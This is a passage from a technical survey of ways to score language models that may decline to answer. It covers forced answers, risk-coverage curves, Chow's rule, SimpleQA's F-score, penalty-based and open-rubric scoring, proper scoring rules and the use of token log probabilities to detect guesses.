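A more serious objection is that a forced answer may differ from the one the model would have given if it had attempted the question without being told to guess. The instruction to guess is part of the prompt, and changing a prompt can change the answer. The forced answer might be better or worse.

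How much this objection matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Forced answers are by definition the right evidence of how well a model does when it has to answer. They aren't needed to measure how far users can trust the answers a model volunteers, because the error rate among attempts and the coverage are enough. The objection matters most when judging whether the model was right to decline, since that depends on what it would have said otherwise.

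Researchers can limit the damage by forcing answers only to the questions a model declined. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, let the model decline on a first run, then repeat only the declined questions without that option. The answers it volunteered on the first run therefore stay unchanged. Trying several wordings of the second prompt would show how much the guesses depend on it.

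Repeated sampling offers a partial check. Pan and colleagues also put each question to a model 100 times and count how often it declines. If it declines a question 80 times and answers it 20 times, a researcher can compare the 20 volunteered answers with the forced one. Choe and colleagues show that a classifier's hidden score can be recovered under a similar condition, which is that the classifier must have some chance of answering every input. If it always abstains on certain inputs, nobody can tell how bad its hidden predictions there are. Their method doesn't apply directly to a chatbot because it assumes that the classifier has one fixed prediction for each input, which it either shows or hides. A chatbot generates its answer and its decision to decline in the same random process, so the 20 runs in which it answers may be those in which it happened to find a better answer.

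Even a sizeable effect from forcing the model to guess would distort the ECE less than the coding error does. Suppose the instruction to guess made five of the ten lucky guesses in the running example wrong and left every confidence at 0.2. The model would then answer 10% of the hard questions correctly, and the ECE would rise from 0 to 0.05, compared with 0.475 when the declined replies were coded as confident errors.

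### Scoring the decision to decline

With a forced answer for each declined question, the researcher can check whether the model declined the right ones. Policy B gives four counts:

| | Best answer right | Best answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered** | 45 | 5 |
| **Declined** | 10 | 40 |

*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called Abstain Accuracy, the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or declined when it would have been wrong. Policy B scores 85% and Policy A 55%. The paper separately reports Reliable Accuracy, the share of attempted answers that are right.

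Abstain Accuracy is easy to understand, but it depends on how hard the test is. If a model's best answers are wrong on 95% of the questions, it can score 95% by declining everything. The measure also rewards bad hidden answers, and researchers disagree about whether it should. An earlier metric by Condessa and colleagues works in much the same way, on the reasoning that a classifier with poor hidden predictions was right to withhold them. Choe and colleagues, who discuss that metric, prefer to reward good hidden predictions when someone may later use them, for example as a backup when the normal system fails. Their counterfactual score is 55% for both Policy A and Policy B.

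Pan and colleagues propose the Refusal Index, which is designed not to change just because a model declines more often. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the first probability always rises with the second, and about 0 if the model declines at random. Neither probability can be observed in a single run, so they estimate the index from the four counts. They assume that each yes-or-no outcome depends on whether a hidden, normally distributed quantity crosses a cut-off, find the correlation between the two quantities that best fits the counts, and convert it to a rank correlation. For Policy B, the result is about 0.89.

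The researchers tested the Refusal Index by giving five models four different prompts on SimpleQA, from bold to cautious. The prompts changed how often the models declined, which also changed their standard scores. On average, the standard deviation was 19% of the mean for accuracy on attempted questions and 9% for the Refusal Index, though the index varied more for Gemma 3 12B, at 23%. Across eight test settings, the index ranked models less consistently than plain accuracy did, scoring 0.47 against 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. It was more consistent only after the researchers statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate. The index also can't assess Policy A, because a model that never declines provides no evidence of how it chooses which questions to decline.

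### Error against coverage

A researcher can consider every possible number of declined questions instead of fixing one in advance. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, supply the theory for classifiers that may reject an input. They study the curve that relates risk, the average error on accepted inputs, to coverage, the share of inputs accepted.

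To draw the curve for a language model, one sorts its forced answers by confidence and sets a threshold. Answers above it count as given and the rest as declined. Lowering the threshold step by step raises coverage, and the error rate among the given answers at each step is a point on the curve. In the running example, the score takes only two values, so the threshold gives two points, 10% error at 50% coverage and 45% error at 100%. Adding the hard questions in random order fills in the curve between them.

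| Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 5 | 10% |
| **60%** | 13 | 22% |
| **75%** | 25 | 33% |
| **90%** | 37 | 41% |
| **100%** | 45 | 45% |

The curve also shows that no threshold brings the error below 10%, because the five mistaken beliefs have the same confidence as the 45 right answers. Someone who needs an error rate of 5% can't use this model with this score.

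*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) draws such a curve for a program that sorts pictures into 100 categories. The program gets 29% wrong when it labels every picture and about 6% wrong when it labels only the half it is most confident about. The paper summarizes a curve by the area under it, which is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

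That area depends on how many mistakes the model makes and how well the score ranks them. To separate the two, Geifman and colleagues subtract the area of the best possible curve, which comes from a score that ranks every wrong answer below every right one. If *e* is the error rate at full coverage, the best area is approximately *e* + (1 − *e*) × ln(1 − *e*). With *e* = 0.45, the best area is 0.121. The area in the running example is about 0.207, so the excess is 0.086. A score that ranked answers at random would have an area of 0.45.

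Yoshikawa and Okazaki's *Selective-LAMA* (2023) used the area to identify guesses that accuracy had counted as knowledge. It takes facts from an existing test and asks a model to fill in one missing word. BERT-base, a small and now old language model, got 62% right when naming capitals and 65% right when naming the language a person spoke. But five common answers, led by English, made up 78% of its replies about languages, and it gave Arabic as Muhammad Ali's language. The five most common capitals made up only 8% of its replies about capitals.

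When Yoshikawa and Okazaki ranked the answers by token probability, the area was 0.121 for capitals and 0.278 for languages. By the formula above, the best possible areas are about 0.083 and 0.070, so the excess is 0.04 for capitals and 0.21 for languages. The model's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones well for capitals but poorly for languages. Across all 41 kinds of fact in one dataset, switching from accuracy to area made less difference. For BERT-base, the share of reference answers that the model's favoured replies would cover had a correlation of 0.39 with accuracy and 0.34 with the area-based score. Scoring by area therefore reduces the credit for lucky guesses but does not remove it.

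To use a curve in practice, the user has to pick a point on it. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user name an acceptable error rate, and their method then chooses a threshold that meets it with high probability. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they could guarantee 2% error with 99.9% probability while labelling almost 60% of the pictures, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the program's top five. A user who cares about only one point has little use for the area under the curve, because it gives equal weight to levels of coverage that the user would never choose.

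### Comparing models at the same coverage

A model that has learned when to decline has no threshold to adjust, so it gives only one pair of coverage and error rate. To compare it with a model that has a confidence score, Zhang and colleagues set the second model's threshold so that both answer the same share of questions, and then compare their error rates. In the running example, Policy B has 10% error at 50% coverage, and Policy A also has 10% error if the researcher keeps only the more confident half of its answers. This result is correct, because the two policies have the same answers and the same confidences. Accuracy had favoured Policy A, and the error rate among attempts had favoured Policy B.

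A lower error rate at the same coverage can still come from two sources. The model may choose better which answers to withhold, or it may simply give better answers. Zhang and colleagues separate these with an exact formula. Let *e* be the error rate before any declining and *c* the coverage. Let *G* be the number of answers the method corrected minus the number it spoiled, as a share of the questions answered, and *D* the share of declined questions on which the original answer was wrong. Then

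error at coverage *c* = *e*/*c* − *G* − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *D*

For Policy B, this is 0.45/0.5 − 0 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.10.

The group used the formula to study TruthRL, a training method that gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with thresholds on the untrained model across three models and three question sets. On average, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong. The figure was only 59.5% when answers were withheld by token log probability, but 84.6% with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of sampled answers vary. TruthRL was therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing what to decline. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, a net gain of about 5% of the questions answered. The result also supports the objection to forced answers, since training a model to decline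 changed what it said when it answered.

*MuninAI* (2026) reports a case where both sources must have contributed. It compares a bare model with the same model inside a software framework built for research groups. On one set of questions, the framework cut the error rate among attempts from 51.8% to 10.4%, while coverage fell from 84.4% to 62.8%. These figures imply that right answers rose from about 41 to 56 in every hundred questions. Declining more questions cannot add right answers, so the framework must also have improved the answers themselves.

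Random declining is a useful baseline because, on average, it leaves the error rate on the answered items unchanged. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, compares random declining with confidence-based declining at 50% coverage. Declining by confidence lowered the error rate for all six models, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Both methods answered half the items, so the gain can't come from answering fewer.

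The same results show why comparing models at only one level of coverage can mislead. With random declining, Gemma 2 9B was wrong on 17.3% of the items it judged and Qwen2.5 7B on 20.5%. When each model judged only the half of the items it was most confident about, both were wrong on 8.4% of them. Gemma was the better moderator if it had to judge every item, but it had no advantage if people could handle the rest.

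## Scoring rules that decide when a guess pays

A model should decide whether to answer a hard question or decline it based on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A scoring rule expresses that harm as a numerical penalty, which determines how confident the model should be before it answers.

### The break-even point

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a declined reply earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, where *L* is the error penalty. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

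*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Declining earns 0, so answering pays when *p* is greater than *L*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

This *t* is the correctness threshold. A test designer who wants a particular threshold can set the penalty to *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 3 gives 75%, and 9 gives 90%.

In the running example, Policy A answers all 100 questions and gets 55 right and 45 wrong. Policy B declines the 50 hard ones and gets 45 right and 5 wrong.

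| | *L* = 0 | *L* = 0.25 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold *t*** | 0% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Policy A** | 55 | 43.75 | 10 | −80 | −350 |
| **Policy B** | 45 | 43.75 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| **Declining everything** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policies tie at *L* = 0.25 because the threshold is then 20%, exactly the model's confidence on the hard questions. Policy B's score falls to 0 at *L* = 9, where the threshold reaches the model's confidence on the easy questions. With any larger penalty, declining every question scores best. A model's total score is above zero only if the fraction of its attempts that are correct is greater than *t*.

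A test can create the same incentive without taking points away by giving 1 for a right answer, *t* for a declined reply and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer then scores *p* on average, so answering is again the better choice when *p* exceeds *t*. Subtracting *t* from the score per question and dividing by 1 − *t* converts it to the scale with penalties. With *t* = 0.75, Policy B scores 45 + 50 × 0.75 = 82.5 points on 100 questions, or 0.825 per question. This converts to (0.825 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.3 per question, which matches its 30 points in the table. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their 2026 paper because they found it easier to explain. If declining earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

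Plain accuracy gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so *L* = 0 and the threshold is zero. A guess then never scores worse than declining, and its expected score is higher if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues proved in their 2025 preprint that declining is never the best reply under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search fails.

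### Exams and Chow's rule

Examiners have long known that this kind of marking rewards bluffing. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that penalize wrong answers or once did, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE.

The traditional correction for guessing on a multiple-choice test with *k* options deducts a penalty of 1/(*k* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. The formula for the threshold then gives *t* = 1/*k*, the chance that a blind guess is right. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point and the threshold is 20%. A student who guesses blindly on five questions expects one right answer and four wrong ones, for a total of 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.

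The correction removes the expected gain from blind guessing but never makes declining the better choice. One of the *k* options must have a probability of at least 1/*k*, so a student who picks the most likely option never expects to lose by answering. The correction is also very weak when there are many possible answers. If a birthday is treated as a question with 365 options, the penalty is only 1/364, and a model with a 1% chance of being right would still gain on average by guessing. A test meant to reward "I don't know" therefore needs a larger penalty than the one that makes a blind guess score zero on average.

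Engineers who built machines to read printed characters faced a similar choice, since a machine could reject a character it could not read clearly. Chow (1957) treated this as a statistical decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow (1970) gave the rule that researchers now call Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with a penalty of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and *c* for a rejection. The best policy is to reject an input when its most likely label has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. This is the reward version of the threshold, with *t* = 1 − *c*. The penalty *c* may also vary between inputs, so the rule allows for questions on which mistakes do more harm.

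Following the rule doesn't require an exact probability for every answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the program should answer if its probability of being correct is above 0.8. Whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. A confidence score can be badly calibrated and still lead to the right decisions, as long as it puts each answer on the correct side of the threshold.

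Confidence errors can lower the score when they move answers across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. A penalty can make declining worthwhile, but the model still has to identify which answers are doubtful. If the model in the running example mistakenly gave its hard answers a confidence of 0.8, it would follow the rule at *L* = 3, answer all 100 questions and score −80.

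### SimpleQA's F-score

Wei and colleagues didn't use a penalty for SimpleQA's single-number score. They combined two percentages, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that were correct. If *C* is the number of correct answers, *A* the number of attempts and *N* the number of questions, these shares are *C*/*N* and *C*/*A*. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

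*F* = 2*C*/(*A* + *N*)

Policy A has an F-score of 110/200, or 55%, and Policy B has an F-score of 90/150, or 60%. Policy B, which declines the hard questions, ranks higher on this test, and that is the right order unless wrong answers do almost no harm.

The incentive to guess becomes clear when one more question is attempted. If the model has probability *p* of getting it right, *C* rises by *p* on average and *A* rises by 1. The new score is higher when

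(2*C* + 2*p*)/(*A* + *N* + 1) > 2*C*/(*A* + *N*)

which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*A* + *N*), or *p* > *F*/2. The threshold is therefore half the model's current score.

Wei and colleagues noticed part of this problem and thanked Kalai for pointing it out. They showed that a guess with at least a 50% chance of being right always raises the F-score. But the threshold above which a guess raises the score is 50% only for a perfect model, and lower for all others. By the scores they reported, it was about 22% for o1-preview, their best model, and about 4% for Claude 3 Haiku. A weak model can thus gain from guesses that are much less likely to be right than those a strong model would need.

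Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% of the questions right and 19.6% wrong, and declined the rest, for an F-score of 8.2%. If it had guessed on every declined question and got a tenth of them right, it would have got 12.6% of all the questions right and 87.4% wrong. Its F-score would have risen to 12.6%, even though it would have given more than four times as many wrong answers.

The threshold also depends on the other questions in the test. Suppose the running example had 10 easy questions and 90 hard ones, with confidence still at 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.2 on the hard ones. Answering only the easy ones would give 9 right answers and an F-score of 16%, so guessing on the hard ones would now raise the score, to 27% if the model answered them all. The best strategy is therefore to decline a hard question in the original test but guess at the same question in the new one, although neither the model's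 knowledge nor the harm from a mistake has changed.

This is a general property of the F1 score, which has the same formula and is often used to test programs that search for or label documents. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that a program with calibrated probabilities gets the highest F1 by applying a label whenever its probability is at least half of that highest score. They also proved that a program with no useful information does best by applying the label to everything. In their case study, a program chose among 26,853 subject terms for medical articles. When it had no useful evidence for a rare term, maximizing the average F1 across terms meant applying that term to many articles.

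A fixed penalty avoids this, because its threshold depends only on *L*. Wei and colleagues suggested one as an alternative but admitted that its size would be somewhat arbitrary. Switching to a penalty can change which model ranks first. GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.4% against 35.0%), but with a penalty of 1, subtracting wrong answers from right ones, it scores lower (−22.6 against −7.2). All eight models in their results would have scored below zero with this penalty, so each would have done better by declining every question.

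### A survey of ten benchmarks

Most benchmarks use neither a penalty nor an F-score. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used in four influential leaderboards. The tests included GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (programming tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam, and nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, declining to repair a program gets the same mark as submitting a faulty repair.

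The exception was WildBench, which uses another language model to rate replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, honestly declining to answer may score worse than giving a false answer, because a reply that gives no meaningful help gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

The survey covers prominent tests rather than a random sample, so it can't show what share of all benchmarks reward guessing. HELM, the large collection behind one of the leaderboards, includes some tests that accept "I don't know". One of them, on social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. But HELM's main leaderboard used five other tests, none of which clearly rewarded that kind of answer.

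Some of the survey is also out of date. The organizers of the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the four leaderboards, stopped updating it in 2025, and Artificial Analysis now gives its hallucination rate metric some weight in its overall ranking of models.

Developers use headline scores to select training data, methods and models. If those scores keep rewarding lucky guesses, developers have a reason to prefer models that guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that adding a few tests for hallucination is not enough.

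### Stating the rule in the question

They propose adding the scoring rule to each question in existing tests, which would make it an "open rubric" question. A "closed rubric" question leaves the rule out. The wording in their 2025 preprint tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

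For ordinary accuracy, the 2026 version states that only fully correct answers receive credit, "so make your best guess if unsure". Epoch AI's later "guessing game" prompt for SimpleQA Verified serves the same purpose and is effectively an open rubric with *L* = 0. The preprint credits Wu and colleagues with earlier prompts that told models the penalty for errors.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice and judges whether its two answers are consistent. It gives the first answer if they are and declines otherwise.

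They ran the models with no rubric and with open rubrics for *L* = 0, 1, 3 and 9. With no rubric, the models' replies can't depend on the penalty, so the same replies can be scored under any *L*. The table gives average points per question, first without the consistency check and then with it.

| | No rubric, *L* = 0 | No rubric, *L* = 1 | Open rubric, *L* = 0 | Open rubric, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
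| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| **Grok 4** | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers per hundred questions, along with about 7 right ones. The first two columns together show the drop in wrong answers. Before the check, GPT-5 scored 0.49 with no penalty and 0.05 with a penalty of 1, so about 44% of its answers were wrong. After the check, about 14% were wrong. Its accuracy, shown in the first column, fell from 0.49 to 0.42. The other three models also lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that column might reject the check.

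With an open rubric, the check raised the score of every model at every penalty, including zero. At *L* = 0, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.51, but the method was different there. The rubric told the models never to decline, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining when the two answers disagreed. The change from a loss to a gain therefore comes partly from replacing a method that declines with one that always answers.

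At *L* = 1, the consistency check helped with or without an open rubric, so the penalty alone was enough to favour the check. The table implies that a penalty of about 0.6 would have been enough for all four models. An open rubric also lets the model adapt to the penalty. Even without the check, every model scored higher at *L* = 1 when it was given the rule, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 gained most from the instruction to guess, which raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46.

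Even with the rule stated, all four models had negative scores without the check at the higher penalties, *L* = 3 and *L* = 9. Each would have scored more by declining every question. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's attempts were right, although the model had been told in the rubric that answering would raise its expected score only if it was more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. The check improved the scores at these penalties as well.

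The experiment tested one method on one set of short questions, and the researchers didn't design it to compare the four models with each other. They used default settings and did not adjust for cost. The check also takes more computation than a single answer, because the model has to answer twice and compare the results.

### A reversal between two models

The same paper contains a clearer example of how hidden scoring can mislead. With no rubric, o4-mini had beaten GPT-5-mini on accuracy, 20.6% to 16.0%, despite giving far more wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, the order reversed:

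| Told to guess | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| **o4-mini** | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The accuracy gap was statistically significant in both settings. GPT-5-mini scored lower at first because it declined 63.2% of the questions, not because it was less able to answer them.

The change in replies also gives a rough idea of how well the model had chosen which questions to decline. When told to guess, it attempted about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the new guesses were right, so declining those questions was the better choice under any threshold above 9%, which corresponds to a penalty of only about 0.1.

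In the original results, GPT-5-mini got 4.6 fewer questions right per hundred than o4-mini and 56 fewer wrong. So o4-mini scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a twelfth (4.6/56 ≈ 0.08) of the credit for a right one. Few people who rely on a chatbot for facts would set the penalty that low.

### Objections to stated penalties

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers, so an open-rubric test measures how a model behaves under unusual instructions. Kalai and colleagues accept this and say that tests without a rubric are closer to real use. Such tests could also measure whether a model recognizes when a mistake would be serious, although someone would first have to decide how serious each mistake is. Under different instructions, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions in one setting and 1.5% in the other, so neither figure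 could have been predicted from the other. A benchmark that only uses open rubrics would miss how a model behaves by default.

The choice of *L* is also a value judgement. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and that overstating such a limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. In the guidance for its own models, OpenAI only ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, and any penalty above zero gives that order.

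Kalai and colleagues reply that a test can be objective even if its threshold is arbitrary or random, provided the question states it. When the threshold is unstated, a model that often declines will score best under some penalties and one that rarely declines under others, but a model that is given the threshold can do best under all of them by changing how often it declines. In the running example, such a model would follow Policy A when *t* is below 20%, follow Policy B when *t* is between 20% and 90%, and decline every question when *t* is above 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration", and researchers can test whether a model does this by comparing its right and wrong answers across several thresholds.

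This reply works for marking a single question, but anyone who ranks models by one overall score still has to choose which thresholds to include. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more questions right per hundred than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong, so it ranks higher of the two only if *L* is below about 0.5. Reporting scores at several penalties would let readers use the one that suits their purpose.

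A third objection is that the grades "right", "wrong" and "declined" are too coarse. A firm wrong answer loses as much as one that begins "I would guess", and a small slip loses as much as a dangerous error. The grades also don't suit long replies such as biographies, which may contain both true and false statements. Kalai and colleagues call the three grades a "false trichotomy" and would like future tests to take account of hedging, but they defend the grades as an improvement on right-or-wrong marking, which gives no credit for admitting ignorance. They also doubt that models should always state a numerical confidence, since people don't want to hear that a chatbot is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. In a test, however, an awkward number does no harm, and it lets the grader tell a hesitant answer from a firm one.

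### Scoring every threshold at once

If a random threshold is acceptable, a test can also average the score over every possible threshold. The model gives its best answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. For each threshold, the grader calculates what the model would have scored by answering if *q* was above the threshold and declining otherwise.

Take the version of the rule that gives 1 for a right answer, *t* for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, and let every threshold between 0 and 1 count equally. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model answers at all thresholds below *q*, which adds *q* × *y* to its average score. It declines at all thresholds above *q*, which adds the integral of *t* from *q* to 1, or (1 − *q*²)/2. The total is

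*qy* + (1 − *q*²)/2 = (1 + *y* − (*q* − *y*)²)/2

The squared term on the right is the Brier score for a single answer. The score averaged over all thresholds therefore rises with accuracy and falls with the Brier score. In the running example, the best answers are right 55% of the time and have a Brier score of 0.125, so the average is (1 + 0.55 − 0.125)/2, or about 0.71.

A model can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence. If its true chance of being right is *p*, its expected score is *pq* + (1 − *q*²)/2, which is highest when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. For a hard question with *p* = 0.2, the expected score depends on the stated confidence as follows:

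| Stated confidence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected score** | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.475 | 0.275 |

A single threshold gives a much weaker incentive to report confidence honestly than an average over thresholds does. With *t* = 0.75, a model that states 0.2 and one that states 0.7 both decline and get the same score. Averaging makes the exact number matter, because each possible value of *q* equals some threshold.

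The combined score also handles a model that is always wrong with 0% confidence and so has no calibration error. Kalai and colleagues compare it with a model that is always right with 0% confidence and so has the largest possible calibration error. Averaging gives both models 0.5, the same as a model that declines everything. The first model's answers are useless, and the second's are correct but come with no reason to rely on them. A model that is always right with full confidence scores 1.

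Averaging doesn't remove the value judgement about *L*, because someone has to decide how much each threshold counts. When all thresholds count equally, those above 0.9 make up only a tenth of the score, which may be too little for medical advice. A tester can give them more weight, and a model will still get its best expected score by reporting its true confidence, as long as every threshold has some weight.

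Rewarding declined replies and penalizing errors are equivalent at any one threshold *t*, but they weight thresholds differently when scores are averaged. The penalty version divides each score by 1 − *t*, which gives more weight to high thresholds. With this averaging, a right answer given with confidence *q* scores *q*, and a wrong one scores *q* + ln(1 − *q*). A wrong answer scores about −1.4 at 0.9 confidence and −3.6 at 0.99, and the loss grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. The Brier version never goes below 0, so it penalizes a near-certain mistake much less.

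Scoring a stated confidence also leaves whoever uses the number to decide when to decline. Kalai and colleagues note that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, and for them it may be better if the model withholds the answer.

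## Using token probabilities to detect a guess

A model should answer when its probability of being right, *p*, is above the threshold *t*, but nobody can observe *p* directly. The log probabilities of the answer's tokens can stand in for it after some corrections, because they also reflect the model's choice of words and its readiness to decline. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Obtain the logprobs of the reply.
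2. Find the tokens that carry the answer.
3. Combine them into one number, adding together different phrasings of the same answer.
4. Remove the probability that the model gave to declining.
5. Recalibrate the number on questions with known answers.
6. Set a threshold.
7. Label the reply.

A few reference points make logprobs easier to read:

| | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind guess at a birthday** | 1/365 | −5.90 |
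| **Blind guess among four options** | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| **Threshold of 50%** | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| **Threshold of 75%** | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| **Threshold of 90%** | 0.90 | −0.11 |

The usual thresholds are all close to 0, so a difference of 0.2 in the logprob can determine whether an answer counts as a guess. Differences between very negative values hardly matter, because answers at −5 and −8, for example, are both guesses under any of these thresholds.

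### Which models return log probabilities

People who run an open model on their own computers can read a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With a hosted model, the provider decides which probabilities to return. Together AI, which hosts open models, returns the log probability of each token in the reply and, on request, up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position.

OpenAI's newest models restrict logprobs more. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they set the model's "reasoning effort" to "none". This setting controls how much the model works through a problem before replying. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so a developer can't use this procedure on the company's most capable model. Switching off reasoning can also change a model's answer, so the logprobs are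 weak evidence about the answers it gives when it reasons.

A request can also fail on a model that supports logprobs. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that both models returned an empty list of logprobs when the request enforced a fixed output format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got the logprob of the chosen token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but an error when asking for two or more alternatives. In a later test in that thread, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4-mini returned the error. These are users' reports about older models, but they are a good reason to test the exact model and settings before relying on logprobs.

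A cap of 20 alternatives hides most of a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, tested whether this matters by running four models with up to 99,000 alternatives visible and then shortening the lists. On multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was the same with five alternatives as with 99,000. In open-ended text, more than 1% of the probability fell outside the top 20 at about one token position in five. The results are self-published, but they make sense because a multiple-choice answer has only a few plausible tokens.

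The cap affects steps that need alternative tokens, such as estimating the probability of declining or adding up the probabilities of different phrasings. It doesn't affect the logprob of a token in the reply.

Sneiderman also warns that some providers return raw logits, the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities. Logits look much like logprobs, but any confidence computed from them is meaningless. The values are not logprobs if any of them is positive, or if the probabilities computed from a list of alternatives add up to more than 1.

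### Finding the tokens that carry the answer

Each token's probability depends on the text before it. In an example from Together AI, a model writes "New" and then " York". The second token has a probability of 0.999998, but that shows only that "York" was almost certain to follow "New". Any doubt about which city to name is reflected in the first token's probability.

When a reply repeats its answer, the second mention usually has a probability near 1 because it copies the first, so the first mention is the one to measure. This works badly when the model reasons in the reply before answering. The first mention may be a candidate that the model later rejects, and the final answer may get a high probability only because it follows from the reasoning. The procedure therefore works best for short, direct answers.

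Tokens outside the answer can hide a guess or make a known answer look like one. Suppose a model guesses a town, with a probability of 0.2, in a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens are near-certain. The average logprob over the sentence is about ln(0.2)/10, or −0.16, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85. The sentence therefore passes a 75% threshold even though the town is a guess. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this, but it can make a well-known answer look like a guess. If the model could equally well have begun the sentence in several other ways, the opening words have low probabilities, which lower the product.

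The effect of the extra tokens can be large. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, reply in a fixed format with one field for a short answer and another for details. About four-fifths of the tokens fell outside the short answer. The average logprob had an AUROC of 0.80 over the short answer alone and 0.64 over the whole reply. Nearly all their questions came with a passage containing the answer, so the difference may be larger or smaller when a model answers from memory.

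A fixed format makes the answer easy to locate, but enforcing it can distort the probabilities. The software blocks every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to "I", perhaps to begin "I don't know", and 0.3 to "A", 0.2 to "B" and 0.05 each to "C" and "D". If the format allows only the four letters, the probability of "A" rises to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Alves and Vermeersch avoided this by running each finished reply through the model again with no tokens blocked and using the probabilities from that second run. A developer who can't do this with a hosted model can request the format in the prompt instead of enforcing it, and check that the replies comply.

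### Combining the tokens

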